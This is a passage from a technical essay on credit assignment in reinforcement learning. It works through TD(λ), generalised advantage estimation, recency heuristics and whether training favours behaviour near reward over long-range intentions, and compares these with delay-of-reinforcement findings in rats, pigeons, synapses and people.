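| Complete trips so far | Place 1 | Place 5 | Place 9 | Place 10 |
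|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.377 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Value moves back by one place per success, so the estimate for place 1 first changes on the tenth trip, by only 0.001. It takes 19 trips to reach 0.5, whereas with full returns it would have reached 0.5 on the first. A three-step return moves value back three places per success and reaches place 1 on the fourth. In real training, failed trips move value too. If the agent goes on at place 9 and then leaves at place 10, the estimate for place 9 still rises towards the estimate for place 10, while the estimate for place 10 falls.

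If the rule uses the one-step TD error as credit for the policy, that credit moves back through the corridor with the value. At place 10, the credit starts at 1 and halves with each trip as the reward becomes expected. At place 9, it is 0 on the first trip and 0.5 on the second and third, then shrinks. The rule therefore heavily favors the last decision only at the start of training.

### Generalised advantage estimation

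So far the λ-return has served to train the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use the same weighting to estimate credit for the policy. Their estimator, usually shortened to GAE, is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

where TD errors after the end of an episode count as 0. This estimate of the advantage takes the place of the credit C_t in the policy gradient. At λ = 0 it is the one-step TD error, and at λ = 1 it is the full return minus the critic's estimate.

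After the first success in the corridor, GAE with λ = 0.8 gives each decision to continue the same number as in the trace column, from 0.13 at place 1 to 1 at place 10. Over a thousand decisions, as in a long output from a language model, the same λ would give the first decision almost no credit for a reward at the end. Both results depend on the critic being untrained.

With an exact critic, the average credit doesn't depend on λ at all. The proof looks at the TD errors in the sum one at a time. The first one, on average over what follows action a_t in situation s_t, is the advantage:

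$$\mathbb{E}(\delta_t \mid s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big(r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big) - v(s_t) = q(s_t,a_t) - v(s_t) = A(s_t,a_t)$$

At every later step, the agent draws a fresh action from its policy. The average TD error there is the average advantage of the policy's own actions, and this is 0 by definition, because v is the average of q over those actions:

$$\mathbb{E}(\delta_{t+l} \mid s_{t+l}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_{t+l})\, A(s_{t+l}, a) = 0 \quad \text{for } l \ge 1$$

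This holds in whatever situation the agent reaches, so it also holds on average after any particular first action. The later errors then contribute nothing to the expected sum, whatever their weights (γλ)^l:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat{A}_t \mid s_t, a_t) = A(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{l \ge 1} (\gamma\lambda)^l \cdot 0 = A(s_t,a_t)$$

Going on at place 9 shows this in a single step. The exact critic's estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the first TD error is 0.25. At place 10 the untrained agent goes on half the time, with a TD error of 0.5, and leaves half the time, with a TD error of −0.5. The credit for going on at place 9 is therefore:

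| λ | If the agent then goes on | If the agent then leaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

All three settings are right on average. A higher λ only adds noise, because it mixes in the agent's luck at place 10.

Schulman and colleagues explain the result through the response function, their term for how much an action changes the expected reward l steps later. The response to going on at place 1 of the corridor is 0 until the final reward, nine steps away, where it is positive. If the TD errors of an exact critic replace the rewards, the whole response moves to l = 0. The action's effect on the distant reward then appears immediately as a rise in the critic's estimate, and the later TD errors are noise that a low λ can safely remove.

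The proof requires a critic that is exact for the agent's current policy. When training changes the policy, the true values change too, and the critic lags behind. An exact critic also has to match the average over many possible futures, which is different from fitting the recorded ones. Schulman and colleagues point out that a critic that fitted a batch of episodes perfectly would make every TD error 0 and leave no signal for improving the policy, so they update the policy before refitting the critic to the same data.

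### What a wrong critic does to credit

Suppose the critic's estimate is off by ε(s), so that V(s) = v(s) + ε(s). Substituting this into the TD errors and collecting terms gives the expected credit:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat{A}_t \mid s_t,a_t) = A(s_t,a_t) - \varepsilon(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\, \mathbb{E}\big(\varepsilon(s_{t+l+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big)$$

The term −ε(s_t) is the same for every action the agent could have taken, so on average it favours none of them. Any bias comes from the last term, which contains the critic's errors in valuing later situations. That term is zero when ε is 0 everywhere, and also when λ = 1, because full returns don't use the critic's estimates for later situations.

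An untrained agent that goes on at place 1 completes the corridor on one trip in 512, so the correct difference in expected credit between going on and leaving there is 1/512. With the critic still at 0, GAE with λ = 0.8 gives 0.8⁹/512, about 13 per cent of that, and λ = 0 gives 0. At place 10 every λ gives the correct difference. An untrained critic with λ below 1 therefore biases learning towards late decisions. Averaging over more trips does not remove this while the critic stays at 0, but the bias fades as the critic learns.

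Schulman and colleagues tested different values of λ and γ by training simulated robots and a cart that balances a pole. The cart did best with λ between 0.92 and 0.99 and γ between 0.96 and 0.99. A two-legged robot learned to run best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99 and γ between 0.99 and 0.995. For a four-legged robot, λ = 0.96 worked better than λ = 0 or having no critic. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from lying on its back, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. The researchers describe the bias at λ = 0 as excessive, though they acknowledge concurrent work in which one-step methods succeeded after suitable tuning.

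In these tests, each step lasted a hundredth of a second and brought a reward, for example for forward speed. With γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, the weights on later TD errors have an effective horizon of about 22 steps, or 0.22 seconds. That was enough for learning to run, but the tests give little guidance on the best λ when the only reward comes at the end of a long episode.

### Tables and shared parameters

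When the critic keeps a separate estimate for every situation, TD(λ) converges to the true values for every λ from 0 to 1, provided that the policy is fixed and keeps visiting every situation, and that the step sizes shrink suitably. The choice of λ still affects how fast and how noisily the critic learns.

A critic with fewer parameters than situations usually can't represent the true values, and in that case λ also affects which estimates it ends up with. Suppose the corridor's critic has to use one number w for both place 9 and place 10, whose true values for the untrained agent are 0.25 and 0.5, and the agent visits place 9 twice as often. Learning from full returns settles on the average of the true values weighted by visits, which is 1/3. One-step learning settles where the TD errors, weighted by visits, cancel out. At place 9 the average TD error is −w/2, because half the time the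 agent moves to a place with the same estimate and half the time it leaves without reward. At place 10 the average is 1/2 − w. Counting place 9 twice, the errors cancel at w = 1/4. One-step learning therefore ends up further from the true values on average, however long it continues.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, limit how large this effect can be for a linear critic, whose estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. They consider a never-ending task with a fixed policy and a discount factor below 1, and measure errors by a root-mean-square that weights each situation by how often the agent visits it. If v* is the closest the critic's features can come to the true values v, and V_λ is what TD(λ) converges to, then

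$$\lVert V_\lambda - v \rVert \le \frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}\, \lVert v^* - v \rVert$$

At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100 for λ = 0, about 21 for λ = 0.8, about 6 for λ = 0.95 and 1 for λ = 1. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the right-hand side is 0, so learning converges to those values for every λ.

The multiplier is a worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy still take it as a strong hint that higher λ gives more accurate final estimates. They give speed as the reason to set λ below 1. Many experiments had found faster learning with intermediate values, though nobody fully understood why at the time.

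The guarantee also requires the critic to learn from situations in the proportions in which the policy visits them. For any other proportions, even one-step learning diverges on some tasks with some linear critics, meaning the estimates grow without limit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a smooth nonlinear critic that diverges on ordinary experience. They called it somewhat contrived and left open whether standard neural networks could fail in the same way. The bound therefore does not cover the deep networks usually used with GAE, for which designers choose λ by experiment.

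### Valuing late reward less and learning less from it

On the corridor's first success, the effects of γ and λ on the updates are indistinguishable. The critic's estimates are all 0, so the credit at place 1 is (γλ)⁹, which is 0.13 both for γ = 0.8 with λ = 1 and for γ = 1 with λ = 0.8.

The two settings lead to different estimates as the critic learns. Once the agent always goes on, the true value of place 1 is 1 in the undiscounted corridor and 0.13 at γ = 0.8. The discounted critic converges to 0.13 because its objective discounts the reward to that value. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.8, the critic converges to 1, and the faint signal that place 1 received at the start does not affect the final estimate. Schulman and colleagues, who judge their robots by undiscounted reward, explain that γ below 1 biases the policy gradient however accurate the critic is, while λ below 1 does so only when the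 critic is inaccurate.

An agent can choose between a reward of 1 after 3 steps and a reward of 5 after 30 steps. The small reward is the right choice at γ = 0.9, but the large one is right at γ = 1. With γ = 1, λ = 0.9 and a critic that predicts 0, the credit is 0.73 for choosing the small reward and 0.21 for choosing the large one. These are the same numbers as under discounting, so early training still pushes the agent towards the small reward. Once the critic predicts 5 at the start of the long route and 1 at the start of the short one, the credit for choosing the long route is on average higher by 4 for any λ, so training pushes the agent towards the large reward.

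That reversal depends on the agent still taking the long route often enough for the critic to learn its value. If the agent abandons that route early in training, the critic gets no further evidence about the reward of 5 and its estimate stays too low. The agent then keeps taking the small reward, even though the large one is worth more under its objective. A small n can cause the same problem, since a ten-step return gives the choice no credit for the large reward until value has moved back along the route over several trips. Raising λ or n, or making the agent explore more, can correct this mistake. The agent trained with γ = 0.9 is already choosing correctly under its objective, so only a different objective would change its choice.

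## Whether behaviour close to reward is strengthened more than long-range intentions

The proximity claim is that training strengthens behaviour close to reward more than the earlier behaviour that led to it. An agent that gives up the long route too early would be one example. If the claim is right, training also favours last-minute habits over long-range intentions.

"Strengthens more" could mean that a single success produces larger updates for behaviour close to reward, that the agent learns this behaviour earlier in training, or that it is stronger after training. An agent can learn one decision long before another and still end up equally reliable at both, so evidence that it learned a behaviour earlier doesn't show that the behaviour ends up stronger.

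### The 30-second rule

The overview *Shard Theory* gives an unusually explicit version of the claim, a crude 30-second rule that reinforces whatever was newly active in the half-minute before a reward. In its example, a baby happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar triggers reinforcement, and whatever produced the baby's last movements becomes more likely to run again when the baby next sees a bright red disc. The rule also reinforces random twitches, but these lead to later rewards too rarely to grow into more than tics. If crying happens to bring a lollipop into view, and seeing it sets off the reaching, the rule strengthens the earlier crying as well as the reaching.

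An intention that has been active for an hour is still active in the last 30 seconds, so the 30-second cutoff alone would not exclude it. The rule excludes a steady intention only because it also subtracts whatever was already active.

Reinforcement learning algorithms have a more gradual version of the cutoff, the fading eligibility trace, but no equivalent of the subtraction. A critic subtracts the return it predicted, regardless of how long any computation has been running. An intention that stays active can therefore keep receiving credit as long as outcomes are better than the critic predicted.

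### Recency in the algorithms

Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, trace the idea behind the fading trace to Richard Sutton, who wrote in 1984 that credit should fall steadily as the time between action and reinforcement grows. To make this precise, they write the critic's target as

$$\hat{G}_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} h_i\,\gamma^i\,\delta_{t+i}$$

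where h_i sets how strongly the estimate responds to a TD error i steps later. The strong recency heuristic requires the weights h_i to fall at every step while staying above 0, as λ^i does for any λ between 0 and 1. The weak one only requires that they never rise and never go below 0. An n-step return satisfies just the weak version, because its weights are 1 for n steps and 0 afterwards.

Early in training, while the critic predicts 0 everywhere, the only TD error comes with the reward itself, so behaviour close to a TD error is also close to reward. This behaviour gets larger single updates and is learned earlier, as it was after the corridor's first success. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent picks up a key, takes hundreds of pointless steps and then reaches the goal. A rule that assigns credit only by closeness in time to the reward gives the pointless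 steps more credit than picking up the key.

Moving the weight to earlier decisions may not be an easy fix. In 1972 Harry Klopf suggested weights shaped like an inverted U, which would suit a task where actions take effect after a known delay. Daley and colleagues tested about the simplest rule of this kind, which ignores the present TD error and applies the next one instead. Their task has two situations and no reward, so both true values are 0. At each step the agent stays with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6, and γ is 0.9.

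Suppose the critic's estimates are 1 for the first situation and −1 for the second. The average TD error in the second situation is 1.18, because the estimate there is too low. But the delayed rule applies this error to the situation one step earlier, which is usually the first, and so raises an estimate that was already too high. Even allowing for the steps on which the agent stays put, the gap between the two estimates grows by about 21 per cent with every full round of updates. Daley and colleagues prove that weights satisfying the weak heuristic can't cause this when the critic keeps a separate estimate for each situation and learns from the policy it is evaluating.

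A steep decline isn't necessary, though. On the random walk with 19 places, they compared the usual smooth decay with weights that fall in steps, after matching the methods for expected speed of learning. The stepped weights did equally well with small step sizes and better with large ones. Cutting the weights to 0 after 10 or 20 steps did worse at large step sizes. The benefit seems to come from the long tail, which carries credit to distant decisions.

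### Credit for changing the prospects

The weights h_i apply to TD errors, which move away from the reward as the critic learns. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, picking each half the time. Its chance of success is 0.9 behind the good door and 0.1 behind the bad one, so it succeeds on half its runs. On one run it chooses the good door and walks 20 steps, during which its chance of success stays at 0.9. It then performs a final act correctly and receives a reward of 1.

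With an exact critic and γ = 1, the choice of door has a TD error of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. The walk has TD errors of 0, and the final act, which brings the reward, has 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. A rule that uses one-step TD errors as credit therefore gives the choice of door four times as much credit as the final act.

The final act still gets less credit than the door choice when a fading trace is added. At λ = 0.9, the door choice gets 0.41 and the final act still gets 0.1. An idle step just before the door gets 0.37, because the trace gives more credit to steps closer to the surprise, not to the reward. Over many runs, the idle step's credit averages 0 because the agent picks the bad door as often as the good one.

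The policy updates differ even more than the credit does. If each choice has its own parameter, as in the corridor, the update is the credit multiplied by 1 minus the probability of the chosen action. That gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the door and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the final act, a ratio of 20. Late behaviour gets the larger update when it goes wrong. If the agent fails at the final act, the credit is −0.9, and the update shifts the parameter by 0.81 towards the right act.

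Some methods build in this kind of credit directly. Pignatelli and colleagues describe RUDDER, a 2019 method that trains a network to predict an episode's total return from the steps so far. It then gives the agent each change in the prediction as an immediate reward, so the agent would receive +0.4 as soon as it chose the good door. In tests, such methods consistently improve on ordinary TD learning when effects are delayed, but there is no proof that the credit they assign is better.

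Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give an example in which the last action can deserve no credit. The agent first chooses between two branches. On the "skill" branch, its last action determines whether it gets the reward, while on the "luck" branch a coin toss determines this regardless of what the agent does. Of the measures they compared, only the advantage and their own method gave the last action on the luck branch zero credit. Pignatelli and colleagues class advantage-based algorithms among those that use time as a stand-in for causation. That fits how the critic learns, but once the critic is accurate, an action just before the reward gets no credit on average unless it made a difference.

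### An intention that stays active

All these comparisons are between single acts, but an intention can last for many steps. Suppose an agent with an untrained critic succeeds for the first time, with γλ = 0.9. The final act gets a credit of 1, the act before it 0.9, and so on backwards. If one intention helped to choose all of the last 50 actions, the parameters behind it collect the whole sum:

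$$\sum_{k=0}^{49} 0.9^k = \frac{1 - 0.9^{50}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 9.95$$

A habit that produces only the final act receives 1 unit of credit. This comparison with the intention comes from arithmetic on the update rule, not from an experiment. It holds only if the intention is active at all 50 steps and makes each chosen action more probable than it would otherwise have been. If the agent would have done the same thing anyway, the gradient for the intention is 0, so the update does not strengthen it. The comparison also assumes that the intention affects each action as strongly as the habit affects the last one.

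| What helped to choose the actions | Credit collected |
|---|---|
| A habit, at the final act only | 1 |
| An intention, at all of the last 50 steps | 9.95 |
| An intention, at only five of them (5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 steps before the final act) | 0.90 |
| An intention, at the first 10 of the 50 steps, after which the agent drops it | 0.10 |

Behaviour close to reward is strengthened more than a plan that the agent forms early and then drops. The same is roughly true for an intention that matters only at a few widely spaced decisions, as many real plans do. But an intention that guides every step is strengthened far more than a habit that acts only just before the reward.

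Even then, the last 20 steps supply 88 per cent of the intention's total credit of 9.95. According to shard theory, reinforcement strengthens an influence in the contexts where it was active. If so, this success mainly strengthens the intention for situations near the goal. How much the intention steers the agent at the start would then depend on how well the network generalises from late situations to early ones. A simple habit of walking forwards would receive the same credit if it shaped the same 50 actions.

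A trained critic changes the amounts, but an intention active for the whole episode still receives more credit than the last decision. With one-step TD errors and γ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, so the intention's total credit is the return minus the estimate at the start. When the untrained agent completes the trip down the corridor, this total is 0.999, compared with 0.5 for the last decision. For a practised agent that keeps going 99 per cent of the time at each place, the figures are 0.096 and 0.01.

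Some methods are designed to give credit to long-lasting behaviour. In the options framework, which Pignatelli and colleagues survey, the agent chooses among extended actions such as "pick up the key" and "open the door", each carried out by its own lower-level policy. A long episode then contains only a few high-level choices, so credit has to pass back through fewer steps. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) applies a similar idea inside sequence models, which include language models. A second network learns internal controllers that each steer the sequence model through a long stretch of actions, and reinforcement acts directly on these controllers. On grid worlds and simulated-body tasks with rare rewards, this succeeded where standard fine-tuning failed. In both approaches, researchers built the long-lasting unit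 into the method, so neither is evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

### Last steps that many routes share

A better argument for the proximity claim is that different routes to a reward often share their last steps. Suppose each episode starts in one of four rooms, and each room has its own passage into a single hallway that leads to the reward. After 100 successes, 25 from each room, each hallway decision has received 100 updates and each passage decision has received 25.

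This difference comes from the objective, so better credit assignment wouldn't remove it. Improving a hallway decision helps on every run, while improving a passage decision helps on a quarter of them. If all the decisions are equally reliable, the exact gradient is four times as large for a hallway decision. The agent therefore learns its late behaviour sooner, even with an exact critic and no discounting.

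This puts habits specific to one route at a disadvantage. A general intention to reach the reward is active from every room, so it is updated on all 100 successes and receives credit in the passages as well as the hallway. This holds only if the network uses the same internal representation on all four routes. If it forms four separate plans, each is updated on only a quarter of the successes.

By contrast, other tasks, such as chess, always start from the same position but rarely end in the same one, so a chess program practises its opening moves far more often than any particular ending. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a related difficulty in tasks with many good routes and no decision common to all of them. Popular algorithms such as PPO tend to stop exploring once they have found a few of the routes, and their estimates for the rest stay poor.

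### Keys, apples and treasure

Early decisions can also be slow to learn because so much else happens between them and the reward. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues studied this in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), using a task on a one-dimensional track. The agent can pick up a key at the first step, then passes apples worth varying amounts of reward. At the end, if it has the key, it can open a door and collect a treasure. In the main test, the door was 100 steps from the key.

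They counted all rewards in full, because discounting can leave an action this far from the treasure with almost no credit for it. But the return after picking up the key includes all the apples, while the return after the decision at the door includes only the treasure. If each apple adds the same amount of independent randomness, the standard deviation from 100 apples is ten times that from one. Being early doesn't reduce the average update for picking up the key, but it makes individual updates much noisier.

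Meulemans and colleagues measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared error of its estimate. For the standard methods, the ratio fell in inverse proportion to the distance between key and door, so at ten times the distance, they need about ten times as many episodes to estimate the gradient equally accurately. These methods also collected a smaller share of the treasures in a fixed number of episodes as the distance grew.

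Their alternative ignores distance and asks whether the agent would still have obtained the reward if it had acted differently. For an action a in situation s and a later outcome u, the contribution is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

Here p(a | s, u) is the probability that the agent took action a in s, given that it later reached u. In the corridor, the agent walks on at all ten places in every trip that reaches the reward, but before training it walks on only half the time. Walking on therefore contributes 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 at every place. If the agent hums half the time at place 7, it also hums there on half the successful trips, so humming contributes 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. Estimating these probabilities takes many runs, but after that a single success is enough to credit walking on without crediting humming.

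The choice of outcome affects how accurately actions are credited. An earlier method, Hindsight Credit Assignment, measures how much an action contributes to reaching a later situation instead of a reward. In the key task, the situation includes whether the agent is holding the key. An agent that collects an apple while holding the key must have picked it up earlier, so the method wrongly credits the pickup for the apple too. This false credit obscures the signal from the treasure. When every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, a version of the method becomes identical to the plain policy gradient with full returns.

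With exact contributions, the new method solved the 100-step task almost immediately. A policy trained with a perfect critic of action values did too, which suggests that delay alone was not the obstacle. Neither the plain policy gradient nor the earlier hindsight method reliably picked up the key in the episodes available. When neural networks had to learn all these quantities, the new method still needed fewer episodes to learn than the others, across 30 runs of each, and the learned critic fell behind. The critic has to predict the apples and the treasure together, whereas contributions are separate for each.

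This separation can break down. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one of the apples, the version that distinguished outcomes by reward size did noticeably worse, while a version that used learned features of the rewarding objects performed well. The contributions also depend on the current policy, so the network that estimates them has to adjust as the agent changes. *Look Back* (2026) approaches the same task by using 44,032 recorded steps to train a model of what would have happened under other choices. Over five trials, this could reduce the new experience the agent needed to learn the link between key and treasure.

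Li and colleagues also compare what happened with alternatives, by replaying an episode in simulation with some actions replaced. They divide the change in return among the actions using Shapley values, a game theory rule for sharing a joint payoff. They tested the method on the skill-and-luck task with episodes of 100 steps. Without added noise, several existing methods matched or beat it. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, it beat all the others, and PPO and the plain policy gradient failed.

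They also calculated credit for a 13-step solution to a small grid puzzle in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Picking up the key got about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later. The credit for the other steps depended on where the replacement actions came from. Nearly every step got a similar share when they came from random behaviour, but when they came from an agent that already knew how to walk to the goal, the steps after the door got almost nothing, because that agent would have taken them anyway.

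### Whether a head start lasts

Late behaviour often gets a head start, from an untrained critic, shared last steps or lower noise. Whether this makes it stronger at the end of training can be worked out for the corridor, where each place has its own parameter x_i. If P is the probability of completing the whole trip and p_i the probability of going on at place i, the average update per episode is

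$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta x_i) = \alpha\, P\, w_i\, (1 - p_i)$$

With exact undiscounted credit, the weight w_i is 1 at every place. Once P is close to 1, this update raises the odds of going on, p_i/(1 − p_i), by about αw_i per episode, however high they already are. Suppose the agent goes on 99 per cent of the time at place 10 and 90 per cent at place 1, so the odds are 99 to 1 and 9 to 1. With α = 0.1, another 10,000 episodes add roughly 1,000 to both. Place 10's head start has then almost disappeared, since the agent leaves by mistake about once in 1,100 visits there and once in 1,000 at place 1.

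An update rule that permanently favours steps close to reward does have a lasting effect. If the designer uses γ = 0.9 and omits the outer factor γ^t, w_i is 1 at place 10 and 0.387 at place 1. Late in training, mistakes are about 2.6 times as common at place 1 as at place 10. Both are rare by then, so even this version of the proximity claim describes a small difference in reliability.

For intentions, the factor 1 − p_i may matter more. If ten separate habits already make the agent go on 99 per cent of the time, an intention that favours the same choices gets a fiftieth of the update it would have got at the start, when p_i was 0.5. Habits that form first can therefore limit how much a later intention is strengthened. The intention would still get credit where the habits fail, for example if the layout of the corridor kept changing. This follows from the update rule for a simple choice,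 but in a large network the habits and the intention might share parameters and strengthen each other.

Behaviour close to reward can also keep its early advantage permanently if the agent stops trying anything else. Li and colleagues tested this with a chain of up to 25 positions. At each position the agent can advance without reward or take a shortcut that ends the episode with an immediate reward. Measured from the start, every shortcut is worth about half as much as completing the chain. All methods began with a recording of one complete success, so they didn't have to discover it. The existing methods, including PPO, could learn short chains, but their performance had collapsed by length 15. Li and colleagues had predicted this, because the agent settles on the shortcuts before credit from the final reward reaches the first position.

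Their own method still succeeded on longer chains in roughly the same number of episodes, but only when it also replayed the parts of past episodes with the largest credit. Because it simulated 16 alternatives per episode, it had no advantage in total simulation. It too got worse on the longest chains.

The shortcuts do lasting damage because they compete with the distant reward. In the corridor, by contrast, the late behaviour is part of the route to the reward, so learning it first helps the agent learn the early decisions. As the agent becomes more reliable at places 8, 9 and 10, P rises, and so does the update for going on at place 1.

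## What animals and people learn from delayed reward

Psychologists were measuring how delay weakens a reward's effect on learning decades before anyone formulated eligibility traces. They call a reward that makes the preceding behaviour more frequent a reinforcer, and the curve of its effect against elapsed time the delay-of-reinforcement gradient. The simplest form of the proximity claim, which concerns single acts, is that this curve falls as the delay grows.

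*Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* explains why such a curve might exist. An earlier response is over by the time the reward comes, so the reward can act on it only if the response left some trace in the animal. The number of events that could have caused the reward also grows quickly as one looks further back in time.

### Gradients in rats and pigeons

Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, measured the curve in 16 thirsty rats. Eight came from a hyperactive strain that researchers use as an animal model of ADHD, and eight from a control strain. Each rat faced a wall of 20 holes. Only one hole gave water, for the first poke after a set interval, which grew from 1 second to 300 seconds over the experiment. For each poke, they recorded how long before the water it came and whether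 the rat poked the same hole again before the next water. They then fitted the curve

$$\text{chance of repeating} = c\,e^{-kt} + b$$

where t is the time in seconds from poke to water, b is the baseline chance of repeating a poke, c is the extra chance at zero delay, and k sets how fast the extra chance fades. The two strains hardly differed in b or c. The average k was 0.95 per second in the control rats and 3.89 in the hyperactive ones, which gives these values for the extra chance:

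| Seconds from poke to water | Control strain | Hyperactive strain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 |

These curves are very steep, and they probably understate how well rats can learn from delayed reward. In other experiments, rats learned a new response when the reward came up to 30 seconds later. Johansen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the many competing responses in their box. The gradients became flatter when they left out pokes at the water hole, possibly because the rats used this hole both just before the water and in the next interval anyway, so some of the repetition near reward was habit. The exact rates also depend on how the curves are fitted. When the researchers pooled the data within each strain instead of fitting each rat separately, k was 0.38 and 0.63, a much smaller gap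 between the strains.

Catania had used a different method with pigeons, changing what the birds had to do to get food. In *Reinforcement schedules* (Catania, 1971), food followed a set number of pecks, either all on one key or in a particular order across two keys. When the rule changed which key an earlier peck had to fall on, such as the third from the end, some pecks moved to the other key while the total stayed the same. Little movement would be expected if food strengthened only the last peck. The share that moved measured how much that position in the sequence contributed, and it depended on the time between the peck and the food. Food therefore strengthened earlier pecks too, by amounts that varied with their position.

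A bird might instead learn the whole sequence as one unit, which the food strengthens as a whole. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* reports that sequences of two responses can work this way in pigeons and rats, while results for longer sequences are inconsistent. In a chain of separate responses, the first gains least because it is furthest from the reward, but if the sequence is a single unit, its first response has no separate delay.

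### Signals that bridge the delay

Delaying a reward usually changes other things too. A basic question in *Delayed Reinforcement of Operant Behavior* (Lattal, 2010) is whether experimenters can separate the delay itself from the signals that accompany it and from changes in how rewards are spread over time. If an animal keeps responding during the delay, its last response may come just before the reward, making the actual delay shorter than planned. Experimenters can restart the delay at each response, but then rewards become less frequent.

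Delay has an effect of its own. One way to test this is to give rewards at the same rate and spacing with and without the delay. *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* did this for a response that two subjects had to make together, and the response still became less frequent as the delay grew. *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* varied the length of a cue separately from the delay to reward. Mice responded at similar rates to cues of different lengths when reward came after 10 seconds, and responded less when it came after 40.

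A signal can nevertheless make a long delay much less harmful. Suppose a light comes on when a rat presses a lever and stays on until food arrives 10 seconds later. Because the light is still on when the food arrives, the rat learns to value the light, and on later trials the light's onset rewards the press immediately. Psychologists call the light a conditioned reinforcer. A critic has the same effect in an algorithm. Once it predicts reward while the light is on, turning on the light produces a positive TD error.

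Killeen (2011), in *Models of Trace Decay, Eligibility for Reinforcement, and Delay of Reinforcement Gradients*, puts this into a simple model. The trace of a brief response fades exponentially, so after D seconds a fraction e^(−kD) is left. A signal that lasts for the whole delay leaves a trace at every moment, and the average of all these traces when the reward arrives is

$$\frac{1}{D}\int_0^D e^{-kt}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-kD}}{kD}$$

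With the control rats' k of 0.95, the two quantities separate quickly:

| Delay in seconds | Trace of a brief response | Average trace of a signal that fills the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.11 |
| 30 | practically 0 | 0.04 |

The values in the last column fall almost hyperbolically, although every trace in it fades exponentially. Killeen also lets the rate of fading depend on how much is going on around the animal, which fits the steep gradients in a box with 20 holes.

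*Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes choice experiments in which animals strongly prefer a reward after a short delay, even when the option with the longer delay yields more reward over time. The animals could value late reward less, as with a low γ, or they could have learned too little about it, as with a low λ and a poor critic. Their preference alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

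### Traces at the synapse

Nerve cells fire in milliseconds, whereas reaching for food or walking into the next room takes seconds. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review a proposed way to bridge the gap. When the cells on both sides of a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, are active together, they leave a temporary chemical flag e there. The flag alone does not change the strength w of the connection. That takes a third factor M, such as a burst of dopamine, which reaches many synapses at once:

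$$\frac{de}{dt} = \text{joint activity} - \frac{e}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = e\,M$$

The constant τ sets how long the flag lasts. This rule is close to TD(λ) in continuous time, with e as the eligibility trace and M in place of the TD error. The match isn't exact, because M could also stand for surprise, novelty or punishment. A negative M weakens the flagged connections.

Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, tested the idea in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine. They used light to control separately when a cell received dopamine and when it received glutamate, which carries the ordinary signal between cells. They measured the spines, the small bumps on a nerve cell where many of its synapses sit, because a larger spine generally means a stronger connection.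 Dopamine enlarged the spines only if it came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. This timing depended on cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule, in the thin outer branches of the cell.

Dopamine that came too early had no such effect, so the window looks more like the inverted U that Klopf proposed in 1972 than a trace that is strongest at once and then fades. A 2-second window is also far too short to explain by itself how rats learn when reward is delayed by 30 seconds. That would require something else, such as a signal that gains value, a slower trace elsewhere in the brain, or a memory of what the animal did.

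### Traces and inference in people

After one success in the corridor, one-step learning changes only the last decision, while a trace changes earlier ones too. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* tested this difference in people, who made a series of choices to reach a goal. On their second visit to a situation two steps before the goal, their choices had already shifted towards the action that had led to the goal. One-step learning would not yet have changed those choices. The size of their pupils also differed in the way expected if people learn with a trace.

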